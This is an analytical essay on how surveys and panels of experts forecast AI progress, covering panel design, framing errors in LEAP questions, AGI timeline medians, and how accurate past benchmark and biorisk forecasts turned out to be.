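$$y_{i2}-y_{i1}=(b_{i2}-b_{i1})+(e_{i2}-e_{i1})+(f_2-f_1).$$

Keeping the wording the same removes the effect of wording changes. Averaging over many people removes most of the random error, which leaves the group's average change of mind.

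A survey that invites new respondents each time, as ESPAI does, has a further problem, because the two groups may have disagreed from the start. Panels are also more precise. If $n$ people answer each time, answers vary between people with standard deviation $s$, and a person's two answers have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference between the two averages is

$$\frac{2s^2}{n}\ \text{with new respondents, and}\quad \frac{2s^2(1-\rho)}{n}\ \text{with a panel.}$$

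With a correlation of 0.75, a panel of 250 measures the change as precisely as two separate samples of 1,000.

A third survey helps show whether a particular person changed their mind or just wavered, which two surveys can't do. Someone who wavered upwards the second time will tend to come back down the third time, while someone who was persuaded will tend to keep their new answer. If the random errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, and real changes of mind in one period don't predict those in the next, the covariance between a person's first change in answer and their second is $-\sigma^2$. Asking twice within a week would also work, since little news arrives in a week, but people may remember and repeat their first answer.

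### 49 researchers, three years apart

The 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* was the first attempt to question the same AI researchers twice. Its organisers wrote to all 352 people who had answered ESPAI in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 gave usable answers to the HLMI question in the same format as before (fixed years or fixed probabilities), so a change of wording can't explain any difference between their two answers.

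| | 50% date in 2016 | 50% date in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The 49 who answered both times | 2062 | 2076 |
| Everyone in 2016, new respondents in 2019 | 2058 | 2060 |

(These dates come from a different way of combining the answers, which is why the 2016 figure differs from the published 2061.)

The forecast from the people who answered twice shifted by 14 years, while forecasts from two separate samples differed by only two. The shift was not statistically significant, and 49 people with widely differing views are too few to establish a change that large, so the comparison doesn't show that asking the same people again makes a forecast less steady.

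Part of the shift may come from the answer format rather than a change of opinion. Respondents to the HLMI question gave a number of years from the survey, not a calendar date, so anyone who answered "40 years" in both 2016 and 2019 moved their predicted date three years later. If all 49 had repeated their 2016 answers, the group's date would have moved from 2062 to about 2065.

The agreement between the two separate samples is also less impressive than it looks. The new respondents got the easier definition of HLMI, which didn't require machines to beat human workers at every task. An easier target should be reached earlier, so this definition may have hidden a shift towards later dates like the one in the panel.

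The news of those years also doesn't explain why the 49 would have become more sceptical. The new respondents expected several narrower achievements much sooner than the 2016 respondents did. For example, their 50% date for an AI-written New York Times bestseller was 2034, compared with 2059 in the earlier survey, possibly because language models had improved. The same progress is unlikely to have persuaded people that HLMI was further away. Chance is the more likely explanation, though 49 answers are too few to rule out a real change.

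The group's date is a poor guide to how much its members changed their answers. If half of them had moved their own dates 20 years later and the other half 20 years earlier, the group's date could have stayed the same.

The 49 weren't typical of the original respondents either. Of these, 14% had taken their undergraduate degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't return, and researchers educated in Asia tend to give earlier dates. This may be why their date in 2016 was already four years later than that of all respondents. It can't explain the move to 2076, because the same people gave both sets of answers.

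### Who answers LEAP

LEAP is a much larger panel with a more demanding questionnaire. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

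The organisers sought the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They listed highly cited computer scientists, researchers with top-rated conference papers, economists who study technology, people who had worked on leading AI models, and research staff at think tanks. They also invited people from TIME magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend others. This reached some company researchers who are not on ESPAI's list of conference authors, but fewer than the organisers wanted. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the target group but only 8% of respondents.

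People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues correct for both imbalances by giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups, and report that this barely changes the results. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as any difference in how laboratory employees who agree to fill in monthly surveys think compared with those who decline.

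Each survey has five or six questions. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes per survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. These are probably underestimates, because the timer stopped whenever someone left the page, even to look something up. Experts spent about eight minutes on each question, around half the time ESPAI respondents spent on their whole questionnaire. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and everyone can win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. The reasons experts gave averaged 92 words.

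LEAP gives panellists feedback between surveys rather than between rounds on the same question, so it is not a Delphi. Panellists can compare their forecasts with the published survey results and, as outcomes become known, their accuracy with other people's. This matters when a question is repeated, because some panellists will have already seen how the others answered.

Panel members will also have had practice, and some will have left. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, and by 4% between the second and the third. As with a Delphi, a comparison over time should therefore include only people who answered both times.

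### The same question nine months later

LEAP first repeated a question in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both this wave and the first, which ran in the summer of 2025.

Panellists forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 on a scale that Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at level 10. Each panellist divided their probability among the levels, and an expected level can be calculated from their answer.

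| People who answered both times | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The share of experts who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters moved from level 7 to level 8.

Individual forecasts changed more than these small averages suggest. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than that. One level is a big difference, roughly the gap between credit cards and electricity. If the changes follow a bell curve, these shares imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels, more than twice the superforecasters' average rise.

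Much of the individual movement was probably random, perhaps because people read the levels differently the second time. Some people may have had good reasons to lower their forecast, but it is hard to think of news from those nine months that would have persuaded one person in nine that AI would matter so much less than they had thought.

However, the experts' average rise is unlikely to be random. The panel has at most 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 were experts. With a standard deviation of 0.9, chance alone would typically move the average of 204 people by about 0.06 levels, but the experts' average rose by 0.20. The same calculation for around 50 superforecasters gives 0.13, a third of their rise. A panel can therefore measure a group's change of opinion well even when many of its members waver.

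Comparing the two waves doesn't show what caused the change. AI systems improved over the nine months, which would explain why all three groups moved the same way. But the Institute had published the first wave's results in November 2025, and the gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 levels to 0.17. Superforecasters may have noticed that experts expected more than they did and adjusted their answers. The Institute could separate the two influences by asking panellists whether they had read the earlier results or, better, by showing those results to a random half of the panel just before repeating a question.

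News can also break while a survey is open. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May, and on 8 May METR published a much higher result for the length of software task that an AI system could complete reliably. The wave included a question on this measure, so panellists who answered in the last three days could have known about a result that earlier respondents hadn't seen.

### A share mistaken for a chance

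A question from LEAP's first wave suggests that more time, payment and written reasons don't protect a panel from framing effects.

Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. The Institute then asked them to predict what percentage of LEAP's panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. Experts' answers for the rapid scenario averaged 23%, and the original report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

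titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, identifies three questions that are easy to confuse:

1. How likely is rapid progress?
2. How likely is it that more panellists will choose "rapid" than any other scenario?
3. What percentage of panellists will choose "rapid"?

LEAP asked the third. A footnote in the report described the second, and the main text reported the answers as if they were about the first. (titotal, who writes under a pseudonym, credits Yarrow Bouchard with spotting the mistake.)

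The three answers can differ a lot. Let $p$ be an expert's probability of rapid progress, $a$ the share of panellists the expert thinks would choose "rapid" if progress had been rapid, and $b$ the share who would choose it anyway. The expected share is

$$S=pa+(1-p)b.$$

With $p=23\%$, $a=90\%$ and $b=20\%$, the expected share is 36%. This is the best answer if the organisers score it by squared error, as LEAP does. If they used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes. So an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely has a good reason to answer with a different number, and which number is best depends on the scoring rule.

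Going in the other direction, the probability is

$$p=\frac{S-b}{a-b}.$$

Someone who answers 23% and expects shares of 90% and 20% thinks rapid progress is about 4% likely. If the same person expected 70% and 5%, the probability would be about 28%. Since nobody asked panellists for $a$ and $b$, the answers can't be turned back into probabilities.

That assumes panellists answered the question they were asked. The scenarios and the question took up three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. One panellist, the superforecaster David Mathers, said afterwards that he had misread the question. If the people who wrote the report confused the three questions, others on the panel probably did too, and the average of 23% may mix answers to all three.

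After the criticism, the Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but the organisers can still count panellists' votes and reward those who predicted them accurately. Ezra Karger of the Institute added that the format helps with stubborn panellists. If someone will call progress rapid whatever happens, their prediction of what their colleagues will say is more useful than their own opinion. Karger also argued that the error did not affect the report's main findings, each of which rested on several questions.

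The last point seems right about the report as a whole, and scoring is an advantage. But the argument about Bob works only if his colleagues' votes are a good guide to the facts and he believes they are. As titotal points out, an answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts the panel, or from someone who thinks panellists will vote at random.

titotal recommends asking for the probability of each scenario first, then adding questions about the votes that the organisers can score. This would also provide a check on coherence. If panellists gave $p$, $a$ and $b$, the organisers could calculate the share each should expect and compare it with the share that person actually predicted.

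Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario describes considerable progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher. Panellists had no option for anything slower. The LEAP team replied that "best matching" covers a world with less progress than the slow scenario, just as it covers one with more than the rapid scenario. This is logically correct, but labelling considerable progress "slow" may still have influenced what people considered moderate.

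Another survey has since used the scenarios. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists and others between October 2025 and February 2026, and compared their answers with those from a LEAP wave in February and March. The table shows the median answers.

| | Slow, economic survey | Slow, LEAP | Rapid, economic survey | Rapid, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
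| Economists | 40% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Superforecasters | 41% | 26% | 10% | 15% |
| Public | 30% | 28% | 19% | 20% |

Karger and colleagues call all of these figures probabilities, and suggest that the two surveys' results may differ because of who took part or when. The wording of the questions could also be a cause. If LEAP was still asking people to predict votes while the other survey asked for probabilities, economists and superforecasters should have given less extreme answers in LEAP, and they did. The public's answers would be nearly the same in both surveys if most people hadn't noticed the difference in wording. This is only a possibility, but comparing surveys of different people can't rule it out.

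### An 80% chance and the year 2050

The eighth wave also included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Institute defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In a footnote to its summary of the results, the Institute gives a different, looser threshold of "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks.

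Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming this does happen before 2100, the median years by which experts gave it a 25%, 50% and 75% chance were 2039, 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, but their year for a 50% chance was slightly earlier, at 2047.

A heading in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives the median forecast as AGI by 2050 and leaves out the assumption. Suppose one person held both of the median views. Their probability of agreement on AGI by 2050 would be

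$$0.8\times0.5=40\%.$$

By the same calculation, their overall probability would be 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches $0.5/0.8$, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional probabilities for 2050 and 2065, so the date is about 2057. Leaving out the assumption therefore makes AGI look about seven years closer.

Even 2057 is not necessarily the panel's median, because the person with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other. Three imaginary experts show the problem:

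| | Chance before 2100 | Middle year if it happens | Chance by 2050 if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 99% | 2080 | 10% | 10% |
| Expert B | 80% | 2040 | 70% | 56% |
| Expert C | 40% | 2050 | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 2050 | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median overall chance is 20%. If A and C swapped their views about the year, the medians in the first three columns would stay the same, but the median overall chance would rise to 50%, because A's answer would rise to 50%, B's would stay at 56% and C's would fall to 4%.

 

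The published medians are compatible with either figure. The Institute could find out which is right by calculating each panellist's overall probability and then taking the median of those probabilities.

The AGI question at least collects a probability, but that probability combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel's judgement. Panellists might take years to agree that a system qualifies, so they could agree later than AGI arrives. The question also requires a panel to exist for the rest of the century, while Murphy and colleagues commit to running LEAP for at least three years.

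The answer format may matter too. LEAP's published answers are the years by which experts think AGI reaches fixed probabilities. In the 2019 survey, new respondents who were asked for years in this way gave waiting times 57% shorter than those who were asked for probabilities by fixed years. If LEAP's experts react the same way, asking them for the probability of AGI by 2040, 2050 and 2075 would produce later dates.

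### How LEAP could test its own wording

The LEAP team says its panel includes tests of framing and plans to publish more about them. The results described here don't include a comparison of randomly assigned wordings, so they can't show whether spending eight minutes on each question makes LEAP's experts less sensitive to wording than ESPAI's respondents.

A panel can run a better test than a one-shot survey, because each person can answer both versions. For the scenario question, the organisers could divide the panel at random into four groups and question them twice, a few months apart:

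| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Probability of rapid progress | Same question |
| Group 2 | Share who will choose "rapid" | Same question |
| Group 3 | Probability of rapid progress | Share who will choose "rapid" |
| Group 4 | Share who will choose "rapid" | Probability of rapid progress |

News should affect groups 3 and 4 in much the same way, while the change of wording pushes them in opposite directions. If $\Delta_3$ and $\Delta_4$ are their average changes, the effect of the wording is

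$$\frac{\Delta_3-\Delta_4}{2},$$

and the effect of the news is the average of the two. Groups 1 and 2 would show how much individuals' answers vary when the wording stays the same.

The February 2026 LEAP wave had 231 experts, or about 58 per group. The middle half of their answers for rapid progress ran from 10% to 30%. With that spread and a correlation of 0.6 between a person's two answers, the test would usually detect a wording effect of four percentage points.

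The background information given to panellists also needs testing. When LEAP asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, it showed panellists a current figure of 2%. A later version of the source study implied about 4.1%. The median expert forecast was 18%, which is nine times the figure panellists saw but only about four times the newer one. If experts reached 18% by multiplying the current figure by nine, the newer figure would have led them to about 37%. If LEAP repeats the question with the updated figure and gets a higher answer, experts may have changed their minds about AI or may only have started from a larger number. Showing each figure to a random half of the panel, with a note on the study it came from, would show how much of the change came from the starting point.

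## How accurate surveys and structured exercises have been on AI

A panel can give much the same answer every year and be wrong every time, so only outcomes can show whether its forecasts were accurate. Enough forecasts about AI can now be checked to score several surveys and structured exercises. Most of these forecasts concern benchmarks (standard sets of problems for testing AI systems) and were made no more than about three years ahead.

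### The XPT's forecasts, three years on

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, on subjects from nuclear weapons and bioweapons to renewable energy and AI. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups had given to results that AI systems went on to achieve, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

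| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The experts' 43.5% forecast on QuALITY wasn't far off, since events with that probability happen fairly often. But both groups had considered a gold-level performance by 2025 very unlikely.

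Across all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, which could easily be chance. More accurate forecasts on climate technology helped the superforecasters catch up. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured directly from the air and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

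In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have understood their field better, or specialists in general may expect fast progress in the technology they work on, and AI happened to advance quickly. Four AI results are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or continuing the current trend. The Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have worked very badly for MATH, on which the best score was only 7% until mid-2022.

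The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. This gain came from combining answers, which any one-shot survey can also do. The median may have beaten the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and it didn't beat the trend.

### Before and after the arguments

Comparing the first and final forecasts is a better test of what the tournament's discussions added. The Institute's summary compares groups of people rather than stages, but Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who has tracked benchmark forecasts since 2021, looked at both stages for MATH and MMLU in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). He reports that superforecasters in the first stage, around July 2022, gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. The best score passed 55% in 2023, reaching 69.6% by the end of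 June, and a Metaculus question by Barnett (2021), *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, resolved at 94.8%.

By the final stage, around October 2022, the superforecasters had raised their MATH forecasts considerably. They were still too low, but closer.

The reason seems to be one piece of news from July 2022, when a model called Minerva raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50%. The superforecasters had apparently missed it or run out of time to use it, but the AI experts had not. In the later stage, one participant cited Steinhardt's tally from the previous year, in which the forecast for MATH had been 12.7% and the result 50.3%, and took it "as a warning to not underestimate future progress". Sharing reasons should help in a case like this, where some participants have a relevant fact that others lack. But three months had passed, and the superforecasters might have learned about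 Minerva without their teammates' help. No group answered twice without discussion, so the improvement can't be credited to the tournament.

MATH and MMLU also allow a fairly close comparison with less structured forecasts, since several groups predicted these scores in the summer and autumn of 2022. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, see the crowd's answer and revise. By Steinhardt's account, the Metaculus forecasts for June 2023 were slightly better than his own, which were good. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU. The MMLU forecast on Hypermind, another platform, was too low, and the result fell far above the expected range.

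XPT participants had forecast 2024 rather than 2023, so Steinhardt judged them against Metaculus's August 2023 forecasts for 2024. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the 2024 score on MATH would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MMLU, the chances were 50% and 30%. If the XPT forecasts had been well calibrated, each of these chances would be about 5%. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the XPT's AI experts, then its superforecasters, then Hypermind.

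This ranking covers only two benchmarks, relies on one forecast as the standard for another, and includes the person who drew it up. Still, it gives no sign that months of paid persuasion produced better benchmark forecasts than Metaculus, an open website. Metaculus probably attracts people who follow AI closely, which would help it on these questions.

Metaculus's wider record on AI is respectable too. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* finds that the crowd comfortably outperformed naive baselines on 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones. An earlier analysis put the crowd's Brier score at 0.237, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but it sampled only a small subset of the questions.

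Steinhardt found one possible benefit of the tournament. The XPT's AI experts did better than the experts he had talked to informally the year before, who had underestimated progress even more than the forecasters had. He suggests that accurate experts may be more willing to register forecasts, and that writing down a number for a small reward makes people think harder. A one-shot survey with prizes could have the same effect on short-range questions.

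A commenter on his post said they had taken part in both the XPT and Hypermind but declined to answer the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. No procedure can easily solve this problem, in which the best-informed person on a panel may be unable to share what they know.

### The first results from LEAP

LEAP's forecasts are more recent, and few have resolved. In November and December 2025, its panellists predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating"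 progress.

The miss looks smaller when counted in problems solved. A reader pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems. When the survey opened, the top four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. A system that can solve 14% of such problems in the long run would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. The forecast was for the highest score by any system, so one lucky result could be enough to beat it. If ten such systems took the test independently, there is about a 39% chance that at least one would solve five or more. GPT-5.2 was probably better than the experts expected, but a 15-problem test can't show that AI was five years ahead of schedule.

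Another forecast will resolve at the end of 2026. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which here means how long a software task can take a human expert before the system's success rate drops below 80%. When LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon was an hour and a half. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, while some panellists were still answering, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, the public's median was already too low, and the other two groups' medians were only about 20 minutes above the new figure.

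The experts' forecast for 2026 implies that the time horizon doubles about every

$$\frac{8.4\ \text{months}}{\log_2(3.4/1.5)}\approx 7.1\ \text{months}.$$

At that rate, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. Yet the median expert gave 2030 as the year by which eight hours becomes 50% likely, while superforecasters gave 2028. The experts either expected progress to slow sharply after 2026 or didn't compare their two answers, though these are medians, so the same people need not have given both. LEAP's organisers could ask panellists who expect a slowdown to explain why, which would make the later forecast easier to judge in 2028.

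### Virology tests and real laboratories

The error that bears most directly on risk was in biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters predicted when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model matched a top team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

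The same experts put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028, but at 1.5% if AI matched the top team on this test by early 2026. AI did, so their answers now imply the higher figure, which is five times the headline baseline.

People don't necessarily revise their forecasts as their conditional answers imply they should. After August 2025, when o3 had already passed the test, the Institute asked 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) a similar question. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the group's median for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the event now included outbreaks that cause a trillion dollars of damage. This was a different sample, so the result doesn't prove that anyone failed to update. But if experts had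 generally come to believe that the virology result raised the risk fivefold, the second group should have given a higher figure.

Their main task was to predict the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory work related to reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use mid-2025 language models, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards. The table shows the predicted share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

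| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters overestimated AI. They also overestimated how well novices would do without it, so part of their mistake was underestimating how hard laboratory work is. The percentages correspond to five successes in one group and four in the other, too few to show that the models made no difference. But four successes among 77 people are hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 13%, so even the superforecasters' forecasts were probably too high.

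The superforecasters' lead over the experts wasn't statistically significant, though the superforecasters did better in most of the resampling tests Parry and colleagues ran. The people who knew AI best expected the most from it, as was also true of climate technology.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's result and each other's predictions. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates of the risk under various future trial results moved closer together. Parry and colleagues say the additional information built consensus. But the forecasters saw the result and the other predictions together, so the greater agreement may come from evidence, conformity or both. Nobody will know until after 2028 whether the new forecasts were an improvement.

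The two studies found errors in opposite directions, so it is too simple to say that experts underestimate AI. The first group underestimated how soon AI would match virologists at answering questions about experiments, while the second overestimated how much AI would help beginners carry them out. The second error may matter more for risk, because a bioweapon requires laboratory work. But models have improved since mid-2025, and the forecasters expected the success rate with language models to rise to 11% by 2030.

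### ESPAI's milestones

The longest record for a one-shot survey comes from ESPAI's questions about specific tasks, such as winning at poker or writing a hit song. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 wave's forecasts. By his count, the researchers had expected nine milestones by then, and ten had happened. The Brier score of the median forecasts was 0.21, slightly better than answering 50% to everything. He calculated that the score would have been worse if the researchers had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to happen 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

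Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared AI researchers' 2016 forecasts with the years in which the milestones happened, and found that six forecasts were too early and six were too late. AI became good enough at poker to win the World Series of Poker in 2019, the year the researchers had expected. It could explain its moves in a computer game by 2022, four years sooner than expected. On this evidence, the researchers had no consistent bias toward forecasting too early or too late.

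Scoring these forecasts takes a lot of judgment. Grace and colleagues report that the ESPAI questionnaire counted a task as feasible if a top laboratory could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to. If no laboratory tries, the task may be feasible for years without anyone knowing. Levermore counted only milestones that someone had publicly reached, which always happens after the task becomes feasible. Suppose researchers correctly predict that a task will become feasible in 2022, but nobody does it until 2025. The scorer will record their forecast as three years too early. This method can't make a forecast look too late, so researchers whose record appears balanced may actually tend to expect things too late.

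Scorers also disagree about what counts. In the discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a reader's evidence changed the scorer's mind about whether AI had met the milestone for the video game StarCraft. With 30 milestones, reversing the verdict on one that forecasters thought 80% likely changes the Brier score by

$$\frac{0.8^2-0.2^2}{30}=0.02,$$

which is half the margin between 0.21 and the score for answering 50% every time.

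Benchmarks reduce this problem but don't remove it. In August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code scored 84.3% on MATH, but the forecasting question on Metaculus excluded such tools. The exclusion appeared in a comment below the question that some forecasters probably never saw.

The 2022 wave did worse than the 2016 wave. One commenter in the same discussion noted that the 2022 respondents put several milestones about five years away, although an AI system had clearly met at least one before the survey went out and ChatGPT met some within months. The commenter suspected that the 2016 wave's success had been luck. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the 2022 respondents also expected AI to be able to write simple Python code from a specification in about 2027, and the 2023 respondents expected this in 2025. 80,000 Hours thinks that AI may have met the condition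 in 2023 and had definitely met it by 2024.

Grace and colleagues' comparison between survey waves supports the commenter's suspicion. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey. If the original dates were about right on average, these changes made the forecasts worse. AI was progressing rapidly during this period, so it is hard to explain the shift as respondents learning from the news. Some of the shift may be noise, because the later respondents were mostly different people and each task drew only a limited number of answers.

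Respondents to the 2023 survey gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible for AI within ten years. Many of the predicted dates have not yet arrived. The first predictions due include several tasks expected by 2028, such as building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model without help.

### A survey of enthusiasts

A much smaller one-shot survey by AI Digest, a newsletter and website about AI, has a better record. From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results on five benchmarks.

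| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts for a year of fast progress, though Epoch judged the respondents fairly close on OSWorld before the result was corrected. The result was first reported as 66.3%, and the correction doubled the error from 6.3 points to 12.6.

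*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%, so anyone who answered afterwards had much less of the increase left to predict.

The forecasts were less accurate on questions other than benchmarks. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The questionnaire gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion, so the outdated baseline explains less than half of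 the error. By contrast, respondents overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, giving the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% for each. Epoch concludes that respondents underestimated how much AI could help people make such weapons, and compares this with the biologists who were surprised by the virology test. But a company's rating of its own model is a weaker measure of that help than a trial with novices, and Active Site's trial found no measurable help from mid-2025 models.

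This survey is hard to compare with LEAP because the two covered different benchmarks in different years, and their participants had little in common. AI Digest's volunteers filled in a form once and got benchmark scores mostly right, while LEAP's paid panel of experts got LiveCodeBench Pro badly wrong. But AI Digest recruited its respondents through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. A group that expects fast progress will forecast well in a year of fast progress, whatever procedure it follows.

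### When everyone errs in the same direction

The AI results in the XPT and LEAP show the limits of combining answers. Suppose each expert's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and a personal part that averages zero and has standard deviation $\sigma$. If the personal parts are independent, the expected squared error of the average of $n$ experts is

$$c^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Adding experts reduces only the second term. If the shared error were 19 percentage points (the gap between the median LEAP forecast of 14% and GPT-5.2's 33%) and personal errors had a standard deviation of 15 points, one expert would typically be off by 24 points. The average of ten experts would typically be off by 19.6 points, and the average of a thousand by 19.0. Inviting more than ten experts would therefore improve accuracy very little.

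Feedback can do better than averaging if somebody on the panel has the missing information and the others recognise it, as probably happened with Minerva. On the Mathematical Olympiad, the experts had much less useful information to share. If they had completely persuaded every superforecaster, the superforecasters' probability of a gold-level performance would have risen from 2.3% to 8.6%, and their squared error would have fallen from 0.95 to 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

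Some LEAP panellists had much higher expectations, including the quarter of superforecasters who expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. A discussion might have spread their reasons, but in December 2025 the other panellists could not have known that this group was closer to the truth than the quarter with the lowest forecasts. The Institute plans to identify the most accurate forecasters and see what else they believe, which could help on later questions.

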